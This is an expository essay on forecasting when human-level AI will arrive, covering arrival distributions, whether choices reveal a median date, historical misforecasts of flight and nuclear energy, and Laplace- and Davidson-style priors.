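# Forecasting when human-level AI will arrive, and whether behaviour reveals a median date

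## Arrival distributions, medians and what a choice can reveal

Human-level AI is artificial intelligence that matches people across nearly all cognitive work. No system is yet generally accepted as an example. Some researchers expect it within a few years, others around the middle of the century or later, and a few doubt it will come at all. Governments, companies and individuals have to plan despite this uncertainty, and many of their plans will work well only if it comes early, or only if it comes late.

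A stated forecast is a date or a set of probabilities that a person reports when asked or publishes. An implied median is a date that an observer infers from the person's behaviour, such as how they save, lend, invest or choose a career, given assumptions about what they want and what each option would bring them. The usual reason for preferring to look at behaviour is that people risk little by stating a forecast. But whether behaviour can reveal a date at all depends on a theory of probability and choice that goes back to the 1920s.

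### Different targets

Forecasters use several names for what they are trying to date. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, has no agreed definition. Most writers use it to mean something close to human-level AI, though some already apply it to existing systems. Transformative AI is defined by its effects, as AI that changes the world on a civilisational scale, for example by doubling the rate of technological progress. It could come before human-level AI if a system that was excellent at research but poor at much else sped up science on its own. It could also come well after human-level AI if human-level systems cost too much to run or regulators kept them out of most workplaces.

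A single label can cover many forecasting targets. In a 2016 study for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, Luke Muehlhauser tried to define "high-level machine intelligence". He proposed a machine that can do 95% of the occupations on the US government's list at least as well as the median worker in each, after at most six months of training and at no more than 10,000 times the worker's cost. He noted that someone interested in jobs might prefer to ask about 70% of occupations, with a year of training and at the same cost as a human worker. Someone worried about losing control of AI might ask when a machine will match the 90th-percentile worker, at any price, in a few occupations such as AI research, computer security and negotiation.

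Each of these has its own date, and Muehlhauser found that published forecasts rarely specify which one they mean. Two people whose forecasts seem twenty years apart may be predicting different kinds of machine. He also pointed out that, with any such threshold, a machine that reaches human level at the last occupation on the list will probably already be far beyond human level at most of the others.

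### The arrival distribution

An arrival distribution is the set of probabilities a forecaster gives to the possible arrival dates, including "never". The following distribution is an invented example for a forecaster at the end of 2026.

| Year of arrival | Chance in each year | Chance of arrival by the end of the period |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 4% | 4% |
| 2028 | 6% | 10% |
| 2029 | 8% | 18% |
| 2030 | 7% | 25% |
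| 2031 | 6% | 31% |
| 2032 | 5% | 36% |
| 2033 | 4% | 40% |
| 2034 | 4% | 44% |
| 2035 | 3% | 47% |
| 2036 | 3% | 50% |
| 2037 to 2056 | 1% | 70% |
| 2057 to 2096 | 0.5% | 90% |
| Never | 10% in all | |

Her median date, the date by which she gives arrival a 50% chance, is the end of 2036. Her mode, the single most likely year, is 2029, though she thinks it 82% likely that human-level AI will not have arrived by the end of that year. Her 80% interval runs from the end of 2028, by which she gives arrival a 10% chance, to the end of 2096, by which she gives it a 90% chance. If she had given "never" 15% instead of 10%, the interval would have no upper end.

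The hazard rate is the chance that AI arrives in a given year if it has not arrived before then. The table shows 3% for 2036, but that is the chance as seen from 2026. She puts 47% of her probability on the years before 2036, so if AI has not arrived by the start of 2036, the chance for that year is 3 out of the remaining 53, or nearly 6%. The hazard rate also explains why the mode can be so much earlier than the median. With a constant hazard of 5% a year, the median is fourteen years away, but the most likely single year is always the next one, because arrival in any later year requires all the years before it to pass without arrival.

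Waiting also changes the median. If 2027 to 2031 pass with no arrival and she learns nothing else, she removes the 31% she had placed on those years and scales up the remaining probabilities to total 100%. Her new median falls in 2052, about sixteen years later than before.

The mean, or average, arrival date does not exist if "never" has any probability. Calculating a mean involves multiplying each date by its probability and adding up the results, and "never" has no date to multiply. Treating "never" as infinitely late makes the mean infinite. Leaving it out gives the mean date assuming AI does arrive, which for this forecaster is in the mid-2040s. The median is still a date as long as "never" has less than half the probability.

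### Deep uncertainty

Nobody knows that the chance for 2033 is 4% and not 3%, and many people would refuse to fill in such a table. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) call this condition deep uncertainty in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, a study for the American research institute RAND. They define it as a situation in which analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, the right model of how the main forces interact, the probabilities to put into the model, or the value of the possible outcomes. The model and the probabilities matter most for arrival dates, so deep uncertainty here means that informed people cannot agree on either.

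The dispute over World3 is an older example of disagreement about a model. This computer model, built for the Club of Rome in the early 1970s, projected that economic growth would exhaust the Earth's resources within a century. Economists objected that it left out prices, which rise as a resource grows scarce and lead people to use less of it or find substitutes. Others objected to its assumptions about technology. As Lempert and colleagues observe, no test could settle what belonged in the model, because the data needed to test it would not exist for decades.

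AI forecasts have the same difficulty. One person extrapolates computing power, while another lists the abilities that machines still lack and guesses how long each will take. In private discussions, Muehlhauser sometimes changed someone's mind about part of their reasoning, but their overall date rarely moved. He suspected the same might be true of his own. His 70% interval was about 10 to 120 years, and he called even that unstable.

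Decision analysis usually handles uncertainty by giving each possible future a probability, weighting the consequences accordingly and picking the action with the best average outcome. Lempert and colleagues think that this breaks down over the long term, because experts consistently underestimate how often they will be surprised and interested parties can choose probabilities that favour the policy they already wanted. They recall that in 1893 the American Press Association asked 74 commentators to describe life in the 1990s. One foresaw that businesses would communicate by electric transmissions and another that three hours would make a long working day, and nobody at the time could tell which of them to believe. Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013) propose an alternative called robust decision making in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*. Planners generate many scenarios by computer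 and look for a strategy that does reasonably well across most of them, so they may never need a median date.

Those who want to keep probabilities can adopt a single distribution, wide enough to cover the disagreement, and accept that its details are only approximate. This distribution still has a median, and they can use it to compare any two plans. Or they can represent their opinion by a set of distributions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) describes such a set as a committee in which each member holds one precise distribution and the committee as a whole represents the person's opinion.

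Suppose a person's beliefs are represented by a committee of three, whose members put the chance of human-level AI by 2040 at 15%, 35% and 60%. The first member thinks human-level AI will more likely than not never arrive, and so has no median date. The second has a median of 2055 and the third of 2035. The person can report that the chance by 2040 is between 15% and 60%, but has no single median date. Averaging the three members' probabilities would produce one, but this requires giving each member a weight, and the evidence may not determine the weights.

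The case for using a set of probability distributions is that a single number claims more precision than anyone's knowledge supports. The philosopher Isaac Levi, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*, held that a person can decline to give one out of "a very clear and cool judgement" that the evidence does not warrant it. But when different distributions in the set favour different actions, the set alone does not settle which to take. Critics who find a single distribution too precise regard it as a fiction, but even a rough one is often useful for planning. The choice between a set and a single distribution matters a good deal for inferring a median from behaviour, because a person who declines to give a single number for Levi's reason has no single median to infer.

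### Probabilities from choices

People's choices can reveal the probabilities they assign to events. The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti defined a person's probability for an event as the price at which they would either buy or sell a bet on it. If 30p is your fair price for a bet that pays £1 if it rains tomorrow, your probability of rain is 30%. An extra pound means more to a poor person than to a rich one, so the theory measures prizes in utility, which is how much the person values them, rather than in money.

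The problem is that utilities have to be measured as well. In a 1926 essay, the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey found a way to get both probabilities and utilities from preferences alone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability*, he began with a proposition whose truth the person does not care about for its own sake, such as that a coin will land heads. One gamble gives the person the better of two prizes if the coin lands heads and the worse if it lands tails. A second gamble swaps the prizes. If the person is indifferent between these gambles, their probability for heads must be one half.

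With an even chance in hand, one can find a third prize that the person values exactly as much as a coin toss between the first two, and so place it halfway between them. Repeating this builds up a scale of utility, and the scale then gives the probability of anything else. Suppose that someone is indifferent between A for certain and a gamble that yields B if X is true and C if it is false. Then

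P(X) = (u(A) − u(C)) / (u(B) − u(C)),

where u stands for utility. If B is worth 100, C is worth nothing and the certain prize A is worth 40, the probability of X is 40%.

The American statistician Leonard Savage generalised the approach in 1954. He proved that if a person's preferences obey certain rules of consistency, there is exactly one set of probabilities, together with a utility scale, for which they always choose the option with the highest expected utility. One of his assumptions, which matters below, is that an outcome is worth the same to the person however the world turns out.

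Probabilities can also be measured without observing choices. Elliott's *The Measurement of Subjective Probability* separates decision-theoretic approaches, like Ramsey's, from epistemic ones, which rest on comparisons between beliefs. For example, we could ask a forecaster whether human-level AI arriving by 2040 is more or less likely than a fair coin landing heads, then change the date until she says they are equally likely. That would give her median without offering her a prize, but as a stated forecast rather than one revealed by her choices.

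### The equal-prize test

We can adapt Ramsey's test for a probability of one half to find a person's median date. We choose a date T and offer the person one of two tickets. The first pays £1,000 if human-level AI arrives before T. The second pays £1,000 if it arrives after T or never. Both pay out at T, so neither has the advantage of paying sooner. If the person takes the first ticket, T is later than their median, and if they take the second, T is earlier. Their median is the date at which they are indifferent between the tickets. The forecaster in the table would be indifferent at the end of 2036.

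A person with a set of distributions might be unable to choose between the tickets over a range of dates, in which case the test would give that range instead of a median. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes this indecision from indifference by how people respond when £1 is added to one ticket. An indifferent person will take that ticket, while an undecided person may still be unable to choose.

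Some patterns of choice fit no single probability. In a problem devised by Daniel Ellsberg, an urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, but also against red than against blue. The first preference requires red to be more likely than blue, and the second requires the reverse. Experiments have given different results on how common this is, and one explanation is that people suspect whoever offers the bet knows something they don't. Similarly, someone might prefer a coin toss to either AI ticket, and an observer who inferred a probability from each choice would conclude that the person gave both "before T" and "after T" less than a 50% chance.

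But the test has a more serious weakness, which affects even people with perfectly precise beliefs. The arrival of human-level AI might change what £1,000 is worth. It could make most goods so cheap that money hardly matters, or put the winner out of work and make the money matter more. In either case, Savage's assumption fails. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions an extreme case, a man in Britain who placed a bet during the solar eclipse of August 1999 that would have paid him a million pounds if the world ended. Whatever odds he accepted, we could learn little from them about how likely he thought the end was, because he could never have spent the winnings.

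A milder case shows the size of the error. The stakes weight of an action is how much it is worth if AI arrives at one time, relative to its worth if AI arrives at another. Here let w be the value of the prize in a world where AI has arrived by T, divided by its value in a world where it has not, and let p be the person's probability of arrival by T. The first ticket is worth p × w and the second is worth 1 − p. Setting them equal gives

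p = 1 / (1 + w).

If money is worth the same in both worlds, w is 1 and the person is indifferent at a probability of 50%, as intended. If money is worth a quarter as much where AI has arrived, w is 0.25 and the person is indifferent at 1/1.25, or 80%. The test then gives the 80th percentile of the person's distribution, and an observer who takes it for the median will be badly wrong. In the next table, only the stakes weight changes, and the forecaster's beliefs stay fixed.

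| Value of the prize if AI has arrived, relative to its value if not | Chance of arrival at which she is indifferent | Date the test returns |
|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 80% | 2076 |
| One half | 67% | 2053 |
| Equal | 50% | 2036 |
| Double | 33% | 2032 |
| Four times | 20% | 2030 |

An observer who knew the weight could correct for it. With a weight of one quarter, making the first ticket pay four times as much in real value would bring indifference back to 2036. But her choices do not reveal the weight. A second person with a median of 2076 who values money equally in both worlds would be indifferent at the same date as she is, although their medians are forty years apart. Ramsey compared a related problem with betting to "separating two different co-operating forces", and the comparison also applies here. A choice reflects probability multiplied by stakes, so inferring a median from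 it requires separate information about the stakes.

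## Flight, nuclear energy and the difference between an unsolved problem and a slow one

Asking people for a date avoids the problem of stakes, because nobody has to value a prize. But stated dates can rest on very different kinds of knowledge. An engineer with forty miles of tunnel left to dig, and a machine that digs ten miles a year, knows the work will take about four years. Someone who says human-level AI is fifty years away may have no such calculation, and may only mean that they cannot see how anyone would build it. The tunnel is a slow problem, while human-level AI is an unsolved one that could turn out to be slow or quick once somebody works out how to approach it. Writers on AI forecasting often illustrate this with the aeroplane and the nuclear reactor, whose inventors misjudged how close they were to success.

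### Flight

In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother Orville that man would not fly for fifty years. He later admitted this and said he had distrusted himself ever since, according to Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Wilbur Wright*. The brothers flew on 17 December 1903. The longest of their four flights that day lasted 59 seconds, according to the magazine American Heritage, and by October 1905 they had an aeroplane that could turn, circle and stay up for half an hour.

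Wright knew as much about flying in 1901 as almost anyone alive. In *Some Aeronautical Experiments*, a lecture to engineers in Chicago that September, Wright (1901) divided the problem into wings, engines, and balance and steering. He thought that people already knew more or less how to build wings that would carry a pilot and engines that would drive them. In his view only balance and steering remained, and he expected the age of flying machines to begin once someone had worked those out. He knew which problem was left, but he had no good way to tell how long it would take to solve.

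The list also left out two problems. The brothers' gliders had produced much less lift than the published tables predicted, so that autumn they built a wind tunnel and measured the lift of different wing shapes themselves. Later they had to work out their own theory of propellers. All of this took about two years.

People outside the Wrights' workshop had even less information. According to American Heritage, the brothers were still unknown to the press and public when they stopped flying in October 1905, and they did not fly again until 1908. For several years after the first powered flight, a well-read person could have believed that powered flight was still decades away.

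### Atomic energy

Ernest Rutherford spoke about atomic energy at a meeting of the British Association for the Advancement of Science in September 1933, but reports differ on how firmly he ruled it out as a source of power. According to the summary in *Nature*, reproduced by the physics blog Backreaction (2011), he warned that hopes of getting power from atomic transmutations were "the merest moonshine". Badash, Hodes and Tiddens (1986), in *Nuclear Fission*, quote a version that applies only to "the means at present at our disposal" and to present knowledge. The wording in *The Times*, given in Today in Science History's *Moonshine Quotes*, has no such qualification. In another version, from a 1939 biography, Rutherford said that physicists would probably never control atomic energy well enough for commercial use.

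It was a sound judgement about the means available in 1933. The year before, John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton, working in Rutherford's laboratory, had split lithium nuclei by firing protons at them. Each split released about 17 million electron volts, but as Rutherford explained in a 1936 lecture, only about one proton in a hundred million split a nucleus. Even at only 20,000 electron volts per proton, the experimenters would have used over 100,000 times as much energy as the splits released. Backreaction compares getting energy this way to making antimatter at a particle accelerator and burning it in an engine.

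Rutherford seems to have known where his argument might fail. In the same 1936 lecture he said that slow neutrons, which the nucleus does not repel, would open up new possibilities if someone could find a way to produce them in quantity using little energy. Around 1930 he had told the secretary of Britain's Committee of Imperial Defence that work on the nucleus might one day matter to the country's defence.

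The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard read about the moonshine speech in a London newspaper. In *Reminiscences* (1968), a transcript of recordings published after his death, Szilard recalled thinking it over as he walked and stopping for a red light at Southampton Row. As he crossed the road, it occurred to him that an element which gave off two neutrons for each one it absorbed could sustain a chain reaction. The reaction would make its own neutrons, providing the ready supply that Rutherford lacked. Szilard did not know which element would work, or whether any would.

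Szilard spent the next five years looking for an element that could sustain a nuclear chain reaction. He patented the idea in 1934 and assigned the patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. He wanted £2,000 to test all 92 elements but couldn't raise it. Beryllium looked promising because of an error in the published mass of helium, and indium because of puzzling radioactivity that turned out to have another cause. On 21 December 1938 he wrote to the Admiralty to withdraw the patent because he couldn't make the process work.

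In the same month that Szilard gave up on the chain reaction, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin found that uranium hit by neutrons produced barium, an element of roughly half its weight. The uranium nucleus was splitting in two, and uranium was the element Szilard needed. Szilard, who had believed in the chain reaction for longer than anyone, heard the news in January, saw at once that the fragments should release neutrons, and telegraphed the Admiralty to cancel his letter.

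Enrico Fermi, then the leading experimenter with neutrons, was harder to persuade. When the physicist Isidor Rabi passed on Szilard's concern about a chain reaction in early 1939, Fermi replied "Nuts!" Rabi and Szilard went to ask him why. Fermi said there was a remote possibility that uranium would emit neutrons and sustain a chain reaction. When Rabi pressed him for a number, he said 10%. Rabi answered that 10% is not remote if we may die of it. The story comes from Szilard, who told it about twenty years later.

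Fermi's 10% was a probability for a physical fact that nobody had yet measured. Szilard and Walter Zinn measured it in one afternoon, on 3 March 1939. According to OSTI's *Leo Szilard*, an official American history, their experiment, Fermi's and a French one all found that about two neutrons were released for each one absorbed. On 2 December 1942, nine years after the moonshine speech and less than four years after Fermi's "Nuts!", Fermi led the team that produced the first self-sustaining chain reaction.

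### What "fifty years away" may report

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), used these episodes in a 2017 essay on why there will be no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence (AGI). He was answering people who wanted to put off work on AI safety until AGI was visibly close. In his view, people who say an invention is fifty years away often mean only that they don't see how to do it. That can be true fifty years before the invention or two years before it, and it feels the same either way, so the estimate can accurately reflect what they know and still be useless as a forecast.

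Yudkowsky gave two reasons why the feeling lasts so long. First, an invention arrives when the people who know most are ready to make it, but most people asked for a date have only average knowledge for the field. Second, people judge difficulty by the tools they have. He asked on Twitter how many years ago the whole research community could only just do with neural networks what one graduate student could now do in a week, and the most common answer was five. But researchers at the frontier never find their work easy, because employers pay them to solve hard problems. Anyone who waits for the work to feel easy before expecting AGI will therefore not expect it until it has arrived.

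Yudkowsky also described asking a panel of well-known AI researchers, most of whom had agreed that AGI was very far off, to name the least impressive thing they were very confident nobody could do in the next two years. After a silence, two of them answered, more tentatively than before. One named a robot that could empty a dishwasher without breaking the dishes. The other named a score of 80% or 90% on Winograd schemas, which test whether a program can work out what a pronoun refers to. The best programs then scored 50% to 60%. Within months a new method reached about 70%, and programs passed 90% in 2019, after the two years were up. Yudkowsky took the silence as a sign that the panel's long dates had not come from any model of progress, since a model that rules things out for decades should also rule out something for the next two years.

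This inference is a bit too quick, because a distant total can be easier to predict than the next step. A doctor may be confident that a smoker's life will be shorter without being able to say anything about next month. But a forecaster who relies on a long-run average should be able to explain what it is an average of, and by Yudkowsky's account the panel had not done so.

Yudkowsky's fire alarm analogy draws on a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, who let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Of the students who were alone, 75% responded, compared with 10% of those who were with two actors who ignored the smoke. Yudkowsky concluded that an alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke is, but is useful mainly because everyone who hears it knows that leaving is now acceptable. He expected every sign of approaching AGI to be open to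 dispute, like the smoke, and people to remain about as uncertain as they were in 2017 until very near the end.

### Testing the argument against other forecasts

People remember the doubts of Wright, Rutherford and Fermi because the thing each man doubted happened soon afterwards. They rarely repeat correct remarks that an invention was a long way off. Yudkowsky accepts that people also said flight was decades away when it was, but he claims that the remark sounds the same whether a technology is decades away or about to arrive. To test that, we would have to compare how often experts say "decades" in each case.

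Suppose that 90% of experts say "decades" when a technology is fifty years off, and 60% say it when the technology is two years off. Hearing one expert say it should multiply the odds that the technology is fifty years off rather than two by 90/60, or 1.5, which makes it weak evidence for the longer wait. If both figures were 90%, the remark would not be evidence either way. The famous mistakes show only that the second figure is above zero.

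Atomic energy is a better test, because Badash and colleagues collected both hopeful and dismissive forecasts from the four decades before fission. In 1900 an American chemist wondered whether radium would soon light bicycle lamps. In 1922 the Russian mineralogist Vladimir Vernadsky was sure that atomic energy would come, perhaps soon and perhaps after a century. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane expected it after travel to the Moon. A January 1933 headline described science as "ready to harness vast force". People who expected atomic energy soon were wrong for about thirty years, so a list of their remarks would make optimists look as foolish as Rutherford.

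But the pessimists do not seem to have become less confident as fission approached. Albert Einstein dismissed the prospect of nuclear energy in 1934. Niels Bohr said in 1936 that the more physicists learned about nuclear reactions, the more remote the goal seemed. Just before the discovery of fission, an official at the US National Bureau of Standards classed atomic power as possible but unattainable in practice. This supports Yudkowsky's claim that such doubt is weak evidence about timing, at least for a technology that depended on one unexpected discovery.

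In AI, the best-known forecasting errors were too optimistic. Herbert Simon and Marvin Minsky were both founders of the field and knew as much about it as anyone. Simon wrote in 1965 that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years, and Minsky wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation. They could not see what would stop the early programs from improving, much as Rutherford could not see what would make his proton beams efficient, and neither kind of ignorance is a reliable guide to the date.

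Forecasts of when a computer would beat the world chess champion erred in both directions. In 1958 Simon and his colleague Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world champion within ten years. It took almost forty, until IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. In 1989 David Levy asked the participants in the computer chess world championship when it would happen. According to Muehlhauser's 2013 essay for MIRI, one participant named the right year, thirteen named years between 1992 and 1995, twenty-eight named years from 1998 to 2056, and one said never. Playing strength had been rising steadily for two decades, and forecasters who simply extended the trend came very close to the right year.

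Long forecasts have sometimes been right too. The most common answer in a 1973 survey of experts, which Muehlhauser thought more representative than most, was that computers would take "more than 50 years" to show adult human intelligence. By 2023, no computer was generally accepted as having done so. But "more than 50 years" could have meant sixty years or several thousand, so being right about that doesn't tell us much about whether experts can predict when it will happen.

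### A list of steps and a rate for each

To know that a problem is slow, a forecaster needs to know what remains to be done and roughly how fast each part will go. Bohr knew much of this about the atomic bomb by April 1939. He had worked out that slow neutrons split only uranium-235, the rare form that makes up 0.7% of natural uranium. A bomb would therefore require separating a large amount of it, which he thought would take the entire efforts of a country. He was forecasting the difficulty of a known obstacle, and the Manhattan Project did need enormous factories. But he was wrong about how much uranium-235 a bomb would need. In 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls calculated that it would take a few kilograms, where people had assumed tons.

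A step that requires a new idea is much harder to put a rate on. Muehlhauser gives the example of David Hilbert, who told an audience in the early 1920s that probably all of them would live to see a proof of the Riemann hypothesis and some would see a proof of Fermat's last theorem, but none would see the proof of a certain result about powers of the square root of two. Hilbert knew exactly what the problems were but got their order backwards. The result about powers was proved within a few years and Fermat's last theorem in 1994, while the Riemann hypothesis was still open when Muehlhauser was writing.

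In 2012 the economist Robin Hanson described how he had tried to estimate AI's rate of progress. He asked researchers who had worked in an area of AI for twenty years how far their own area had come in that time, as a fraction of the distance to human-level ability. The usual answer was 5% to 10%, with no noticeable acceleration. At that pace the whole distance would take 200 to 400 years, much longer than the timelines such researchers tend to give when asked directly. An advantage of Hanson's method is that his respondents were judging progress they had seen themselves and did not have to imagine the future.

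But these researchers could not reliably say what fraction of the way they had come, because they did not know how much was left. Muehlhauser objected to such estimates on the grounds that nobody knows how to divide up human abilities or how much weight to give each, and that software tends to improve in fits and starts. The answers may be a good record of how much slower progress had been than the researchers once hoped. Turning them into a date assumes that the next 5% will take as long as the last, and that progress in one area does not spread to the others. Neither assumption is safe when a single general method takes over many areas at once, as has happened since 2012.

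Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who also led Tesla's self-driving work, discussed AI agents in an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He thought agents that a company could employ like a human worker or intern were about a decade away. He said existing agents forgot what people taught them from one day to the next, handled images and other kinds of input too poorly, and were not good enough at operating a computer. He thought all these problems were difficult but solvable.

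Karpathy based his rate partly on self-driving cars, which gave impressive demonstrations decades before they carried paying passengers without a driver. He said each added nine of reliability takes about the same amount of work, so going from 99% to 99.9% takes about as much as going from 90% to 99%. He based the total on roughly fifteen years of watching predictions in the field succeed and fail, and said that on average it felt to him like a decade. His forecast is the easiest to check of the long and medium-length ones described so far, because one can see whether the items on his list are being solved. Its weak point is that he got from the list to ten years by experience and analogy, without estimating each item separately.

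Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, an AI alignment researcher, argues in *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* (2023) that the list itself is unknown. He defines AGI as something that affects the world as humanity does, by working out how to work things out and then using what it learns to make powerful artefacts. He believes the first AGI will combine a number of significant ideas about intelligence, as important as gradient descent or universal computation, and that some are probably still missing. Many of these ideas have to come one after another, so adding researchers will not speed them up much.

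He gave AGI a 3% to 10% chance of arriving in the next 10 to 15 years and a further 40% to 45% chance over the 45 or so years after that. His median was about 2075, with a long tail beyond. He stressed that these were rough guesses. Because he did not know how many insights were missing, he allowed that the rest of the work could take only a couple of decades, despite his late median.

Much of Benson-Tilsen's essay replies to people who expect AGI soon. A common argument is that the old obstacles have gone and nothing now stands in the way. He answers that a bridge needs somebody who knows how to build it, and that failing to see why it would fall is not enough to keep it up. The researcher Carl Shulman argues that computing power for AI is growing so fast that the field is running through the possible requirements unusually quickly. Benson-Tilsen accepts the reasoning but says that it works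 only if all the necessary inputs are growing, and that original thinking about intelligence is growing much more slowly than computing power.

In a later comment, apparently written no earlier than December 2024, he said that he still basically agreed with all of his forecast. When a reader asked what AI would be unable to do soon, he named inventing many mathematical concepts that mathematicians find interesting, doing insightful science on its own, and matching the language models of the time with 1/300 as much training data. He also worried that a system might meet the letter of such a test in a way that missed his point. That worry is reasonable, but it makes it harder for others to tell when events count against his forecast.

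### One missing step or ten

Two people can agree on the median date for human-level AI and still disagree by a factor of a hundred about the chance that it arrives in the next decade. Suppose both put the median 30 years away. One thinks it requires a single discovery, with the same hazard rate every year. The other thinks it requires ten discoveries, and that work on each can begin only when the one before it has been made.

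The single discovery behaves like a radioactive atom. Caesium-137, a product of uranium fission, has a half-life of about 30 years, and an atom of it that has survived for a century is no more likely to decay tomorrow than a new one. The chance that such an event happens within t years, when the median is m years, is

1 − 2^(−t/m).

With a median of thirty years, the chance of discovery within ten years is 1 − 2^(−1/3), or about 21%. If ten years pass without the discovery, the median is still thirty years away. Anyone reasoning correctly from this assumption will therefore keep saying "thirty years" until the discovery happens.

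For the person who believes ten discoveries are needed, suppose each stage has its own constant hazard and all ten are equally hard. The total time is the sum of ten such waits, so it follows a gamma distribution of shape 10. For the median to be 30 years, each stage must take about 3.1 years on average. Finishing within ten years would require the stages to average a year or less. One discovery can easily come three times faster than expected, but ten in a row rarely do because slow ones offset quick ones, so the chance of finishing within ten years is about 0.2%.

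The next table gives the chance of arrival for different numbers of equal stages, with the median fixed at 30 years.

| Stages remaining | Within 10 years | Within 20 years | Within 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21% | 37% | 69% |
| 2 | 11% | 31% | 77% |
| 3 | 6% | 26% | 82% |
| 5 | 2% | 20% | 89% |
| 10 | 0.2% | 12% | 96% |

More stages make both arrival in the next ten years and a very long delay less likely. Someone who believes in ten stages is confident that both are unlikely, and that confidence has to come from knowing that there are ten, that none is finished, and how long each takes. If the stages can overlap, or if a discovery makes the later ones easier, the low probability of arrival in the next decade no longer holds.

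Uncertainty about the number of stages also changes the answer a good deal. A person who thinks one stage and ten stages equally likely should give arrival within ten years a chance of about 10%, the average of 21% and 0.2%, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a single stage. Benson-Tilsen suggested a similar model that mixes distributions with different numbers of stages and then adjusts for how many people are doing original research. So a belief that ideas are missing justifies a near-zero chance for the next decade only when combined with confidence that many are missing.

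### When the hazard rate is unknown

The caesium model requires a known hazard rate, and nobody knows the rate for AI. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a rule for such cases. He imagined someone who knew only that the sun had risen on each of the past N days and wanted the chance that it would rise tomorrow. If every value of the daily chance from 0 to 1 is equally likely at the start, then after N sunrises the chance of another is (N + 1) / (N + 2).

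We can apply the same rule to a run of failures. Researchers usually date the field of AI from a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956. Seventy years have passed without human-level AI, so the chance of another failure next year is 71/72. The chance of failure in each of the next ten years is

71/72 × 72/73 × … × 80/81 = 71/81,

since everything but the first numerator and the last denominator cancels. This leaves about a 12% chance of success within ten years. Setting 71 / (71 + k) equal to one half gives a median k of 71 years.

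Under this rule, unlike in the caesium model, each year of failure is evidence that the hazard rate is lower than previously thought. The median date is therefore always about as far in the future as the start of the effort is in the past. Counting in months instead of years makes little difference after so long, and gives about a 12.5% chance of success in the next ten years.

The rule's forecast for atomic energy depends heavily on when the counting starts. Someone in September 1933 might have counted from 1903, when Pierre Curie and Albert Laborde found that radium keeps itself warmer than its surroundings. Thirty years of failure would give a 24% chance of success within ten years, which looks sensible given that Fermi's reactor ran in 1942. But someone who thought the real effort began with the discovery of the neutron in 1932 would have counted only one year of failure, giving an 83%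 chance over the same period.

The more basic problem is that the rule gives the first trial a 50% chance of success. Someone using it at Dartmouth in 1956 would have given AI a 50% chance of arriving within a year and a 91% chance within ten years, making them more optimistic than Simon or Minsky was.

### Davidson's semi-informative priors

In a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson tried to fix this. He defined AGI as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no more than the cost of a human. He then imagined someone who had been isolated since 1956 and had heard each year only how much effort had gone into AI and that AGI had not arrived. He asked what probability that person should give to AGI arriving by 2036.

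Davidson kept Laplace's way of learning from failure but let the user change four inputs. The first is the chance of success on the first trial, which Laplace fixes at 50%. The second is the date when serious attempts began. The third is the definition of a trial, which can be a calendar year or a certain proportional increase in either researchers' total work or the computing power used to train the largest systems. The fourth, which Davidson calls the number of virtual successes, controls how quickly failures lower the estimate. Laplace's rule in effect starts with one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, and giving less weight to the imaginary success makes the real failures count for more.

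With one virtual success and a first-trial probability of 1/X, the chance of success on the next trial after n failures is 1/(X + n). The chance of success within the next k trials is

k / (X + n + k − 1).

Laplace's rule is the case where X is 2. To choose a better value, Davidson considered other technologies that a serious field of science was explicitly trying to build, and others that had transformed work and society. He settled on a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100 for a trial of one calendar year, and thought anything above 1/50 or below 1/3,000 would be hard to defend. The table below applies his formula at the end of 2026, after 70 years of failure.

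| First-trial probability | Chance within ten years | Median, in years from the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 12% | 71 |
| 1/100 | 5.6% | 169 |
| 1/300 | 2.6% | 369 |
| 1/1,000 | 0.9% | 1,069 |

The starting probability matters much more than the seventy years of failure. Someone who began with 1/300 has moved only to 1/370. Davidson concluded that the lack of AGI so far is not strong evidence that it won't arrive soon. He also concluded that anyone who gave AGI less than about a 5% chance by 2036 must have been relying mostly on a belief, held before the research began, that it would take hundreds or thousands of years.

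However, calendar years are a poor measure of effort, because AI research uses far more people and computing each year now than it did in the 1960s. If a trial is defined as an increase in research or computing instead of a calendar year, the coming years contain many more trials. Davidson found that this change could raise the estimate by a factor of two to four. His results for arrival by 2036, calculated from the end of 2020, were as follows.

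| What counts as a trial | Low first-trial probability | Central | High | High, with counting from 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| Researcher effort | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| Computing power | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

To combine these, he gave each of the three kinds of trial an initial weight of 30% and gave the remaining 10% to the possibility that AGI can never be built. He then updated the weights to reflect the failure to build AGI so far. His central estimate of the probability of AGI was 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100. Other inputs he found plausible gave 1% to 18% by 2036 and 5% to 35% by 2100. Davidson said he had set the weights by intuition. The first-trial probability affects the result most and has the least evidence behind it.

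He also tried models in which researchers must reach several goals, together or in sequence. These lowered the chance of success in the first decades after 1956 but gave similar figures for 2036, because he did not assume that any particular number of goals was still unmet in 2020. These models help correct the ten-stage calculation above, which gives a tiny chance of arrival within ten years because it assumes that all ten stages lie ahead. After seventy years of work, researchers may have completed some of those stages without recognising that they were necessary.

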